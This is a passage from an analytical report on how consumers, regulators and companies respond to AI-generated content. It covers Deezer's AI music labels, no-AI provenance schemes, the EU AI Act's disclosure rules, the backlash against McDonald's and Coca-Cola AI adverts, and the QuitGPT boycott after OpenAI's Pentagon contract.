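Deezer credits its own measures for the low figure. Keeping tracks out of recommendations probably reduces listening, but most new songs get few listeners, whoever makes them. A fair test would compare Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI music freely.

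Fraud may explain Deezer's policy better than listeners' complaints do. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so every fake stream takes income from other musicians. At the rates above, fraudulent AI streams, which Deezer refuses to pay for, would take between 0.85% and 2.55% of a pool divided this way, or up to €25,500 of every million euros.

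The order of events supports this reading, since Deezer was labelling AI music five months before it published its first survey of public opinion on it. The new search switch looks more like a response to listeners, since it does nothing about fraud and 45% of users in a survey wanted to filter AI music out. It is unclear whether the policy has paid off commercially. Rijo (2026), in *Deezer direct revenue gains 7% as partner subscribers drop 17%*, reports mixed results for the third quarter of 2026, but those also depend on prices and deals with partners.

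### Whether listeners can tell

In November 2025 Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the polling firm Ipsos. It included a listening test with three tracks, and Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music.

If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, someone guessing at random would pass one time in eight, so about 87.5% would fail. The 97% failure rate is worse than that, so either the tracks misled people or the test counted "don't know" as a wrong answer. The result is good evidence that most people can't reliably recognise AI music from a few examples, but it does not mean that only 3% have any ability to do so.

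A second survey a year later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026), reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data showed that 57% of people had some. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists (74 + 57 − 100). Listeners evidently can't always tell whether a human made the music they play, which makes human authorship a credence quality in music too.

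In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on all AI music, including songs people made with some help from AI. Deezer's new switch, however, won't apply to AI-assisted tracks because they are harder to detect, chief executive Alexis Lanternier told Reuters (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026). Deezer paid for both surveys and promotes itself as the service that labels AI, so it has an interest in showing that listeners want labels.

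### What a no-AI label needs

A no-AI label can guide buyers only if it has a definition, someone checks that producers meet it, and those who misuse it are penalized. Honest producers can use the label to mean different things if it has no definition, and dishonest ones can use it falsely without consequence if there are no checks or penalties.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | What happens to offenders |
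|---|---|---|---|
| *Heretic*'s credit | Generative AI, undefined | Nobody | Bad publicity |
| Human Provenance in Film | Any machine-learning tool, in three categories | Nobody, since buyers rely on the producer's signature | The producer is liable |
| Bandcamp's ban | Music made wholly or substantially by AI | Bandcamp, with listeners' reports | Bandcamp removes the music |
| Deezer's label | Fully AI-generated tracks | Deezer's detector | Deezer labels the track and stops recommending it |

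Deezer has the strongest check, and it works without anyone's cooperation, partly because Deezer's definition is so narrow. The film standard's definition is much broader, which makes compliance almost impossible to verify, because no detector can establish that nobody on a crew of 200 used an AI feature in their editing software.

The more a No AI Used label is worth, the more policing it needs, because producers gain more by lying. As an invented example, suppose the label raises the price of a film by 5%, and a producer caught lying ends up with 20% less than the film would have earned unlabelled. If p is the chance of being caught, a false label is profitable when (1 − p) × 5 is greater than p × 20, that is, when p is below 20%. If the label raises the price by 10%, lying is profitable whenever p is below 33%. This is a difficulty for MSC's plan, because a signature without an audit will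 become less trustworthy if human-made films start to command a premium.

### How people judge false claims about AI

How much a false label harms a company depends on how people react when they find out. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested this with 401 Americans, who imagined buying cover from a fictitious health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate their cover, and rated the company on seven-point scales.

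| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used no AI, and used none | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Said it used no AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but didn't | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasize that attitudes toward the insurer that falsely denied using AI were 1.27 points lower than toward the one that truthfully denied it, a large effect (0.97 standard deviations). Falsely claiming to use AI made no detectable difference compared with using AI and saying so. They conclude that people feel more betrayed when a company hides its use of AI than when it exaggerates it.

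But the two insurers that denied using AI differ in both honesty and AI use, because the one that lied had used it. Comparing the liar with the insurer that admitted using AI better isolates the effect of the lie. The liar scored only 0.37 points lower for attitude and 0.09 lower for renewal. With about 100 people in each group, the renewal difference could easily be chance, and the attitude difference is only just large enough to suggest a real effect. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from using AI at all.

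This result weakens the hope that fear of exposure will keep labels honest. A company that used AI did almost as badly when it admitted this as when it was caught lying, so it has little to lose by lying. The honest company without AI did clearly better than the rest, which is encouraging for MSC. However, the results may not apply to film, because people have more reason to resent an algorithm that cuts their medical cover than one that draws a crowd in a battle scene. The experiment also measured intentions, not purchases.

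### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires some AI labels. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, explains that the article sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a format that software can read. An amendment to the Act postponed this duty until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August. The mark can be invisible to the audience. It helps platforms such as Deezer detect AI content, but they don't have to tell listeners.

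Deployers have to tell the public about two kinds of content:

- Deep fakes are images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its makers need only disclose that it exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The law firm Bird & Bird draws film-makers' attention to this lighter rule. A line in the credits may be enough.
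- AI-generated text needs a disclosure only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then the duty lapses if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. That is much stronger than any penalty in the private schemes, but the rules cover little of what audiences have complained about. An AI-written novel falls outside the text rule because it isn't published to inform the public. A song by an invented AI singer may not be a deep fake if it resembles no real artist. China's rules are broader and since September 2025 have required visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content.

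MSC has tried to connect its standard to the European rules. In March 2026 it asked the EU's AI Office to adopt, as a supplement for the film industry, MSC's test of whether AI replaced a human role, according to Human Provenance in Film's *The conversation*. It also asked for temporary legal protection for productions that disclose AI use under an industry standard. That protection would give producers a reason to sign the form whether or not audiences see the label.

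## Advertising: why McDonald's withdrew an AI advert and Coca-Cola made another

Most people who see an advert did not choose or pay to watch it, so they can't cancel it or ask for a refund. Anyone who wants to punish a company for using AI in an advert has to stop buying its products. In December 2025 McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advert after three days of ridicule. Coca-Cola had faced similar ridicule a year earlier, but it kept its AI-made adverts running and then made more.

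### McDonald's in the Netherlands

The 45-second McDonald's advert called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year". It showed Santa sitting in a traffic jam and a Dutch cyclist loaded with presents slipping in the snow, and invited viewers to escape to a McDonald's, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Ruined my Christmas spirit’*. The Dutch agency TBWA\Neboko and the production company The Sweetshop made the advert with generative AI. The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025) reports that McDonald's took it off YouTube on 9 December.

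Viewers disliked both the look and the message of the McDonald's advert. They called it "creepy" and "soulless", and its frantic cuts made some of them dizzy, according to eWeek's *McDonald’s Pulls AI Christmas Ad After Mockery Over ‘Creepy’ Holiday Scenes*. The advert cut so often because AI video tools struggled to keep a scene consistent for more than a few seconds. The article described the technology as the main problem.

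McDonald's instead blamed the advert's theme. In a statement to the news agency AFP, published by BNN Bloomberg (2025), the company said it had wanted to show how stressful the holidays can be, but had noticed from comments and foreign press coverage that many guests love them. It also called the episode "an important learning" as it explored "the effective use of AI", wording that does not commit it to stop using AI.

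McDonald's had a reason to prefer blaming the joke rather than the use of AI, since bad jokes are easier to avoid than the technology. But a gloomy Dutch advert filmed with actors would probably not have made the news in Ireland and Australia. AI therefore explains most of the attention, though the theme made the advert harder for McDonald's to defend.

Melanie Bridge, The Sweetshop's chief executive, defended the advert. She wrote on LinkedIn that AI was about "expanding the toolbox", not replacing craft, and said the team had hardly slept for seven weeks. If so, using AI may not have saved much labour.

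### Coca-Cola

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three AI-made versions of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 advert in which lit-up red trucks drive through the snow. Critics complained about flickering wheels, awkward lighting and uncanny people, according to TechRadar's *Coca-Cola faces backlash again for missing the spirit of the holidays* (2025).

A year later the company released two more AI versions with better visuals and mostly animals, which are easier to make convincing than people. Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola’s effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?* (2025) found the result much improved. Creative Bloq's *Coca-Cola's AI ad just ruined Christmas... again* called it a mess that contradicted the company's own slogan, "Real Magic".

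Coca-Cola defended its use of AI by saying the technology was here to stay. Supercar Blondie's *Coca-Cola says 'the genie is out of the bottle'* (2025) takes its title from a remark by Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI. Thakar also said that critics had objected to the craftsmanship in 2024 and that it was now ten times better. His reply addresses complaints about details such as the wheels, but not the objection that a company of Coca-Cola's size should pay film crews and animators.

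The company also had some evidence that ordinary viewers didn't share the critics' opinion. System1, a firm that tests adverts by asking a panel how they make people feel, gave the 2024 advert 5.9 stars, the top of its scale. People who post about an advert are not a random sample of its viewers, and many of the angriest work in creative trades that AI threatens. But the panel may have been responding more to the 1995 idea of trucks and snow, which people wrote, than to the way Coca-Cola remade it.

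Sales figures are weak evidence of whether the AI adverts helped or hurt the companies. Coca-Cola sold 2% more by volume worldwide in the last quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, but a loss of a few thousand customers would not show up in a total that large, and prices, weather and rival promotions also affect it. Neither company has published an estimate of how its AI adverts affected sales.

### Why one gave way and the other didn't

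If few customers left either company, the two probably responded differently because Coca-Cola had more to lose by conceding. McDonald's Netherlands gave up one short film in one country, which would have been useless after Christmas anyway. Coca-Cola would have had to replace the centrepiece of a campaign that ran in many countries and give up a faster way of working. Its marketing chief, Manuel Arroyo, told the Wall Street Journal that a production the company used to start a year ahead now took about a month.

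The adverts also had different messages. Coca-Cola's featured trucks that people already associated with Christmas, whereas McDonald's joked about hating Christmas. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the message and how much from the cost.

Some people suspect that companies don't mind the anger. Creative Bloq asked whether Coca-Cola had made another AI advert because of the backlash, and FlowingData (2025), discussing McDonald's, raised the idea that all publicity is good publicity. The suspicion has some merit, since newspapers around the world gave free coverage to an advert made for Dutch customers.

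But attention is worth most to companies that few people have heard of. Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen (2010) found that bad reviews in the New York Times raised sales of books by unknown authors by about 45% and reduced sales of books by established ones by about 15%. Almost everyone already knows Coca-Cola and McDonald's, so cheap publicity better explains adverts from start-ups that set out to annoy people. Readers in Australia are also unlikely to bring much business to a restaurant in Utrecht, and McDonald's would have had little reason to delete the film if it valued the attention. In King's study of boycotts, losses in share price grew as articles accumulated.

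### What the companies did for Christmas 2026

Coca-Cola's new American advert, "Enjoy Joy", shows families and friends celebrating together. Trade journalists treated it as a retreat from AI. Kelly's *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026) contrasted it with the earlier AI-generated adverts, and Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) said the company had avoided AI after a lukewarm public response. Coca-Cola has not confirmed that this was the reason, and its press release, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), does not mention AI.

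The retreat is smaller than it looks from the headlines, because American viewers already had a more conventional Coca-Cola advert in 2025. That year's campaign included a third film, "A Holiday Memory", which the company listed separately from the two AI-driven ones and planned to show in North America, Latin America and parts of Asia and the Pacific.

Coca-Cola is showing last year's advert again in Austria, according to medianet's *Coca-Cola startet Weihnachtskampagne 2026 mit Truck-Tour und Gewinnspiel* (2026). Europe was not among the markets listed for "A Holiday Memory", so the repeated advert is probably one of the AI films. In October 2026, Foley's *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (2026) criticised an AI-made advert for Fanta, another Coca-Cola brand. Coca-Cola has at most conceded by dropping one item in one market, and it has announced no policy.

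McDonald's hired Macaulay Culkin to reprise his *Home Alone* role, this time in an empty restaurant. The agency Wieden+Kennedy in Toronto made the global campaign, according to MarketingNews' *Macaulay Culkin vuelve a quedarse solo, esta vez en un McDonald’s* (2026). More About Advertising's *Home Alone, again* (2026) describes a nostalgic promotion with a themed meal and collectible socks to sell. McDonald's could easily have wanted that without the previous year's backlash in the Netherlands, so the campaign may not be an apology.

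### What people tell pollsters and what they click on

Gartner (2026) reported in March that half of the 1,539 American consumers it surveyed in October 2025 said they would prefer to give their business to brands that do not use generative AI in "consumer-facing messages, advertising and content". The finding does not cover companies that use AI only elsewhere, such as in their warehouses. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

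Respondents could state a preference without giving anything up. Someone can sincerely prefer a soft drink with human-made adverts and still buy Coca-Cola because it tastes better or is on offer. Gartner's announcement also leaves out how the other half answered, so some of them may not care.

Studies of online adverts measure behaviour instead. The best-known used data from Taboola, a company that places adverts on news sites and other pages. According to AdNews' *Study* (2026), people clicked on AI-made adverts 0.76% of the times they appeared, against 0.65% for human-made ones. The rate for AI-made adverts was therefore about 17% higher.

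The gap may have little to do with AI, because advertisers who use it may also sell products that attract more clicks. The researchers therefore compared "sibling ads", which the same advertiser ran in the same campaign on the same day. MediaPost reports that, in this comparison, adverts made with and without AI performed about equally well. AdNews says that Taboola commissioned the study. Taboola benefits from the finding because it offers advertisers an AI tool for making adverts. The researchers came from Columbia, Harvard and other universities, and their paper is less favourable to AI than the raw numbers.

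That paper, *AI in Disguise* by Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, also found that the average AI advert did about as well as a human-made one. But Netzer (2026), one of the researchers, reported that in 4,633 sibling ads, AI images got more clicks than human-made ones only when they did not look AI-generated. According to the Technical University of Munich's summary, vivid colours made people suspect AI, while large, clear faces made them think of a human photographer.

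People took 45% of the adverts for human-made, according to EMARKETER's *AI ads that feel human drive stronger engagement*. The Munich summary gives a figure of about 59% for adverts that seemed potentially human-made, presumably because the two sources use different cut-offs.

Smaller studies also find no general aversion to AI adverts. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, tested adverts that were shown 4.9 million times on X. Adverts made by a person working with AI held viewers' attention as long as adverts made by two people. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI videos drew more clicks than images or generic videos, though the researchers warn that novelty may explain part of this.

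A click shows that someone was curious about an advert, but not that they bought anything. EMARKETER does report that AI adverts did not lower the quality of conversions, the purchases or sign-ups that follow a click. Clicks also don't measure the reactions of people who see an advert without clicking, which is nearly everyone. At a rate of 0.76%, 9,924 of every 10,000 appearances end without a click, and annoying 500 people who would never have clicked wouldn't change the rate. This matters a great deal for Coca-Cola, whose Christmas adverts are meant to make people feel warmly about a drink they will buy in a shop weeks later.

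A more basic problem with comparing the clicks to Gartner's 50% is that most people looking at a small advert beside a news story don't know whether its maker used AI, so they can't act on a preference for human work. One would expect equal click rates whether people don't care about AI or care but can't recognise it.

### Adverts with an AI label

Comparing adverts with and without an AI label can separate people's response to the advert from their response to knowing that AI made it. Lee and colleagues found that adverts made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than human-made ones on Google's display network, while using AI to alter a human design did not increase clicks. When they told people that an advert was AI-generated, clicks fell by 31%, according to The Decoder. If both figures applied to the same advert, a labelled AI advert would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human-made one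 (1.19 × 0.69 ≈ 0.82).

So the preference that people express in surveys does affect what they do once they know AI was used, at least when acting on it means giving up almost nothing. Ignoring an advert is that easy, so the result doesn't show that 31% of customers would give up a product they like. In the short-story experiment by Abel and Johnson, readers who learned that AI had written the story still paid to finish it.

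*Zorgt AI voor de herwaardering van handgemaakte campagnes?* (Fonk, 2026) describes a thesis by Demi van der Mei at Radboud University in which an AI label lowered people's intention to buy. The thesis suggests this was mainly because the label made the brand less credible, not because the advert seemed less authentic. People seem to infer that the company did not make the effort to produce the advert properly. Reviewers on Steam made the same complaint about games with AI art.

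Advertisers can conclude that AI works best when nobody notices it, and few would voluntarily add a label that cuts their clicks by almost a third. The law may have to require disclosure. New York State has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since June 2026, with fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. A large advertiser could treat these fines as a small production cost.

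### Brands that promise not to use AI

Some companies have turned dislike of AI into a selling point. In October 2025 Aerie, an American underwear and clothing brand, promised on Instagram not to use AI-generated bodies or people in its marketing, and the post drew tens of thousands of likes. A month later the radio company iHeartMedia told its stations to describe themselves as "guaranteed human". It promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play songs by synthetic singers presented as human. It cited its own research, in which 90% of listeners wanted their media to come from real people.

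Neither promise looks like a typical concession, because no campaign seems to have forced it and neither company gave up much that it was already doing. Aerie had stopped retouching its models in 2014 and built its brand on that decision. AI-generated models would have undermined that brand, so the new promise protected it. iHeartMedia competes with streaming services that have far more music, and its presenters are one of the few things those services can't easily copy.

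Still, Aerie would have had less to gain from its promise if other companies had not annoyed people first. That August, readers had criticised *Vogue* for carrying a Guess advert with an AI-generated model. Public anger at one company can change another's behaviour by creating a market for the alternative. A promise made for marketing reasons can bind a company as much as one made under pressure, because critics could easily attack the company for breaking it. But such a promise will probably last only as long as customers reward it.

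Handmade Christmas campaigns raise the same question about motive. Prada's for 2026 combines actors with cartoon characters drawn by the veteran animator John Pomeroy, and the company published a film of the work in progress, which Fonk suggests may serve as proof that it was made by hand. Levi's chose clay animation, having been criticised in 2023 for planning to use AI-generated models to show more diverse bodies. But its back-to-school campaign had also brought in less demand than expected, according to Karlovitch (2026), in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*, so it needed something different in any case.

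These promises cover what audiences see and hear. iHeartMedia still encourages its staff to use AI for scheduling, audience analysis and editing. In January 2020 it dismissed hundreds of employees, many of them presenters, while promoting new "AI-enabled" centres that would centralise more of its work. Listeners who hear "guaranteed human" are told that the voice is a person's, but they can't tell from the slogan how many jobs the station has cut.

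## The boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Many Americans deleted ChatGPT and installed a rival's app at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. They could switch within minutes, whereas someone who boycotts Coca-Cola has to give up the drink. Hours before the agreement, the US government had broken with Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, because Anthropic insisted on two limits to military use. OpenAI tightened its own contract three days later.

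### QuitGPT's first demand

The QuitGPT campaign to boycott ChatGPT was already several weeks old by then. It began when public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The activists also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

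In early February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop donating to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's own political fund. It listed other grievances, including adverts in ChatGPT and users who had lost touch with reality after long conversations with it, but attached no demands to them. OpenAI could therefore have met QuitGPT's terms without changing its models. Brockman had told Wired that he donated to support the AI industry and was on "Team Humanity", according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*.

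The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman promoted the boycott in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He thinks boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, as QuitGPT was. The marketing professor Scott Galloway was running a much harder campaign at the time, which asked people to give up Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as well. He later narrowed it to ChatGPT.

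### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's amendment

Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Farrant, in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later insisted on the right to put Claude to any lawful use. On Thursday 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, ruled out two uses:

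- Mass surveillance of Americans. US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which he considered incompatible with democratic values.
- Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei thought that such weapons might one day prove vital to national defence, but that current AI systems were too unreliable to run them.

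The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to those it had just rejected from Anthropic.

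On Saturday OpenAI published part of the contract. Claude reached first place in the US App Store that day, and a Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to answer thousands of questions on X. He also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

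On Monday 2 March Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He published the message on X, along with new contract wording that the two sides had agreed on but not yet signed. QuitGPT's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day, after OpenAI had conceded.

The Pentagon confirmed in a letter on 4 March that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

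### What changed in the contract

OpenAI published both versions of the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Terms announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
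| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban includes "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the system without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | No change |

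The second row shows the most important improvement. The first version protected only "private information", which arguably left out the location and browsing records that companies sell openly. Amodei had warned about this gap two days before OpenAI published its terms.

The new version is still ambiguous. A ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching a foreigner. The ban also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting any surveillance the law allows. The exclusion of the NSA does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI quoted, so its legal force is unclear.

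The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements make up for this. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, its own filters check how the Pentagon uses the models, and staff with security clearance stay involved. These arrangements are a real safeguard, but a weapon with a good data link could in principle use a model in the cloud.

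OpenAI also said that later changes in the law could not loosen the contract, because it refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties agreed to it. But of the rules named in the published terms, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would tie it to one version. Outsiders can't check whether the rest of the contract prevents later legal changes from loosening it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, complained in SA Observer that OpenAI had not released enough of the text for anyone to verify its claims.

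Some OpenAI employees had doubts about the first version of the contract. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that it left legitimate questions unanswered and that the new wording addressed them. But he added that nobody's safety should depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. But a Pentagon official told Axios the amendment proved that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

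### What the numbers measure

The most widely quoted figure comes from the data firm Sensor Tower. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The usual day-to-day change over the previous month had been 9%. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level.

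Lee gives no totals, so it is hard to tell how many people left. The number of Americans using the app each day is more informative. It fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Much of the weekend drop may therefore have been the usual dip when people are away from work and school. Also, deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and a person can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

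Futurism reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. (Some later summaries wrongly give the March figure for May.) ChatGPT also had about 62% more users than a year before, so uninstalls would have risen by about 62% without any boycott if the same share of users had uninstalled. Allowing for this, people uninstalled the app about 3.2 times as often in March as a year earlier (5.13 ÷ 1.62) and 1.4 times as often in April (2.32 ÷ 1.62). This correction is rough, because the user figures come from the second quarter and may cover different countries, but it suggests that most of the surge had passed within two months.

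Claude's first place in the App Store is also easy to overrate, because app rankings reflect new downloads and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Claude had ranked 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

QuitGPT's own totals include much more than cancellations. In February TechRadar reported 17,000 signed pledges to cancel, while Futurism reported over 700,000 supporters. The campaign's website let people take part by promoting the boycott on social media, which probably explains most of the gap. Farrant says that a total of 1.5 million a few weeks later included cancellations, shared messages and sign-ups. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) gives a similar description of the 2.5 million that the campaign claimed in early March. By June the campaign was claiming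 four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

The MediaPost columnist, who had cancelled a subscription, wrote that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid plans, which is probably far too high. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, the organisers later estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org could not verify that figure. The organisers also said uninstalls rose by almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day.

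### What the boycott could have cost OpenAI

ChatGPT's main subscription cost $20 a month. According to Alberto in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in late 2025, and its target for 2026 was about $30 billion. That makes $25 billion a reasonable estimate for the time of the boycott. The table assumes that everyone who cancelled stayed away for a year.

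| Subscribers who cancelled | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (everyone QuitGPT counted in early March) | $600 million | 2.4% |
| 250,000 (one in ten of them) | $60 million | 0.24% |
| 200,000 (the organisers' later estimate) | $48 million | 0.19% |

The campaign can't have come near the upper limit in the first row, because its total included people who had only shared a post. Even the lower rows may overstate the damage, because they count the full price rather than OpenAI's margin after computing costs. Losing a free user may even save the company money, unless adverts earn more than the answers cost.

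Institutions can make a bigger difference than individuals. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. If the university cancelled, OpenAI would lose as much money as it would from about 4,200 cancelled subscriptions.

OpenAI did not disclose the value of its Pentagon contract in its announcement. If it was worth about as much as Anthropic's $200 million contract, the loss of 200,000 subscribers would take just over four years to cost OpenAI the same amount. To lose that much in one year, OpenAI would have needed about 830,000 subscribers to leave for the full year. Giving up the contract would also have risked more than the contract's revenue, since the government's treatment of Anthropic that week had shown how it might respond. The need for political goodwill usually adds to the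 pressure on a boycotted company, but here it gave OpenAI a strong reason to resist the boycott.

Alberto also compared the boycott to an experiment on social conventions by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in which groups of 20 people switched to a new norm once about a quarter of them pushed for it. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. Alberto concedes that the experiment was not about products. The threshold is also too high, because a campaign can succeed by making one decision worse for the company than the alternative, long before it threatens the company's survival.

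### Why OpenAI amended the contract

Changing the contract's wording was a much smaller concession than giving up the contract. The Pentagon maintained that it had no intention of spying on Americans, so it gave up little by promising not to, and OpenAI kept the work. Even moderate pressure could therefore have been enough to get the wording changed.

The backlash almost certainly caused the change. OpenAI had defended its terms in detail on Saturday and asked to revise them within two days, and Axios' sources linked the revision to the criticism. It is much less clear that cancelled subscriptions mattered. Nobody at OpenAI could have known by Monday how many of the people who deleted the app would stay away. Several other pressures had arisen over the same weekend:

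- Staff objected. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. Altman addressed his apology to employees before he shared it with the public, which suggests that their opinion weighed heavily.
- The press covered the story intensely, as one would expect of a public fight between a president and an AI company. In King's study of earlier boycotts, coverage predicted concessions better than lost sales did.
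- OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year. A company in that position has more to fear from a bad reputation than its current revenue shows.
- Critics had found a specific flaw. The amendment closed the gap for purchased data that Amodei had described, whereas QuitGPT's slogans were about "killer robots" and mass surveillance in general.

The boycott probably strengthened the first three of these. A 295% rise makes a striking headline, and employees who already had doubts could see that the public shared them. But OpenAI's concession followed the lawyers' and researchers' objections much more closely than the boycotters' demands.

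QuitGPT had by then extended those demands. It wanted OpenAI to bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and to end the political donations. The organisers told Psst.org that they would continue until someone had verified that OpenAI had met both demands. OpenAI has partly met the first with its surveillance clause, but the campaign seems to have achieved nothing on donations. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that Brockman had given another $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes AI regulation.

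### ChatGPT's growth after March

ChatGPT kept growing, though at a slower rate than its rivals. In May it became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (2026). TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's monthly users had increased by 62% in a year and Claude's by 640%. Claude's percentage looks large because it started from a tiny base. It had 56 million monthly app users in the second quarter, about 48 million more than a year earlier, while ChatGPT had gained about 380 million.

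ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell to 46.4% by the end of May, its first time below half, according to Nolan (2026). Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. The boycott should not be credited with this fall. On a narrower measure, mobile apps in the United States, ChatGPT's share had already dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the Pentagon contract and largely before QuitGPT. Over the same year, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

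Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its other products, as *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) also notes. People angry about donations to Trump were unlikely to switch to Grok because of Musk's politics, and QuitGPT told its supporters to avoid it. Grok's rise is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT was losing ground for ordinary commercial reasons.

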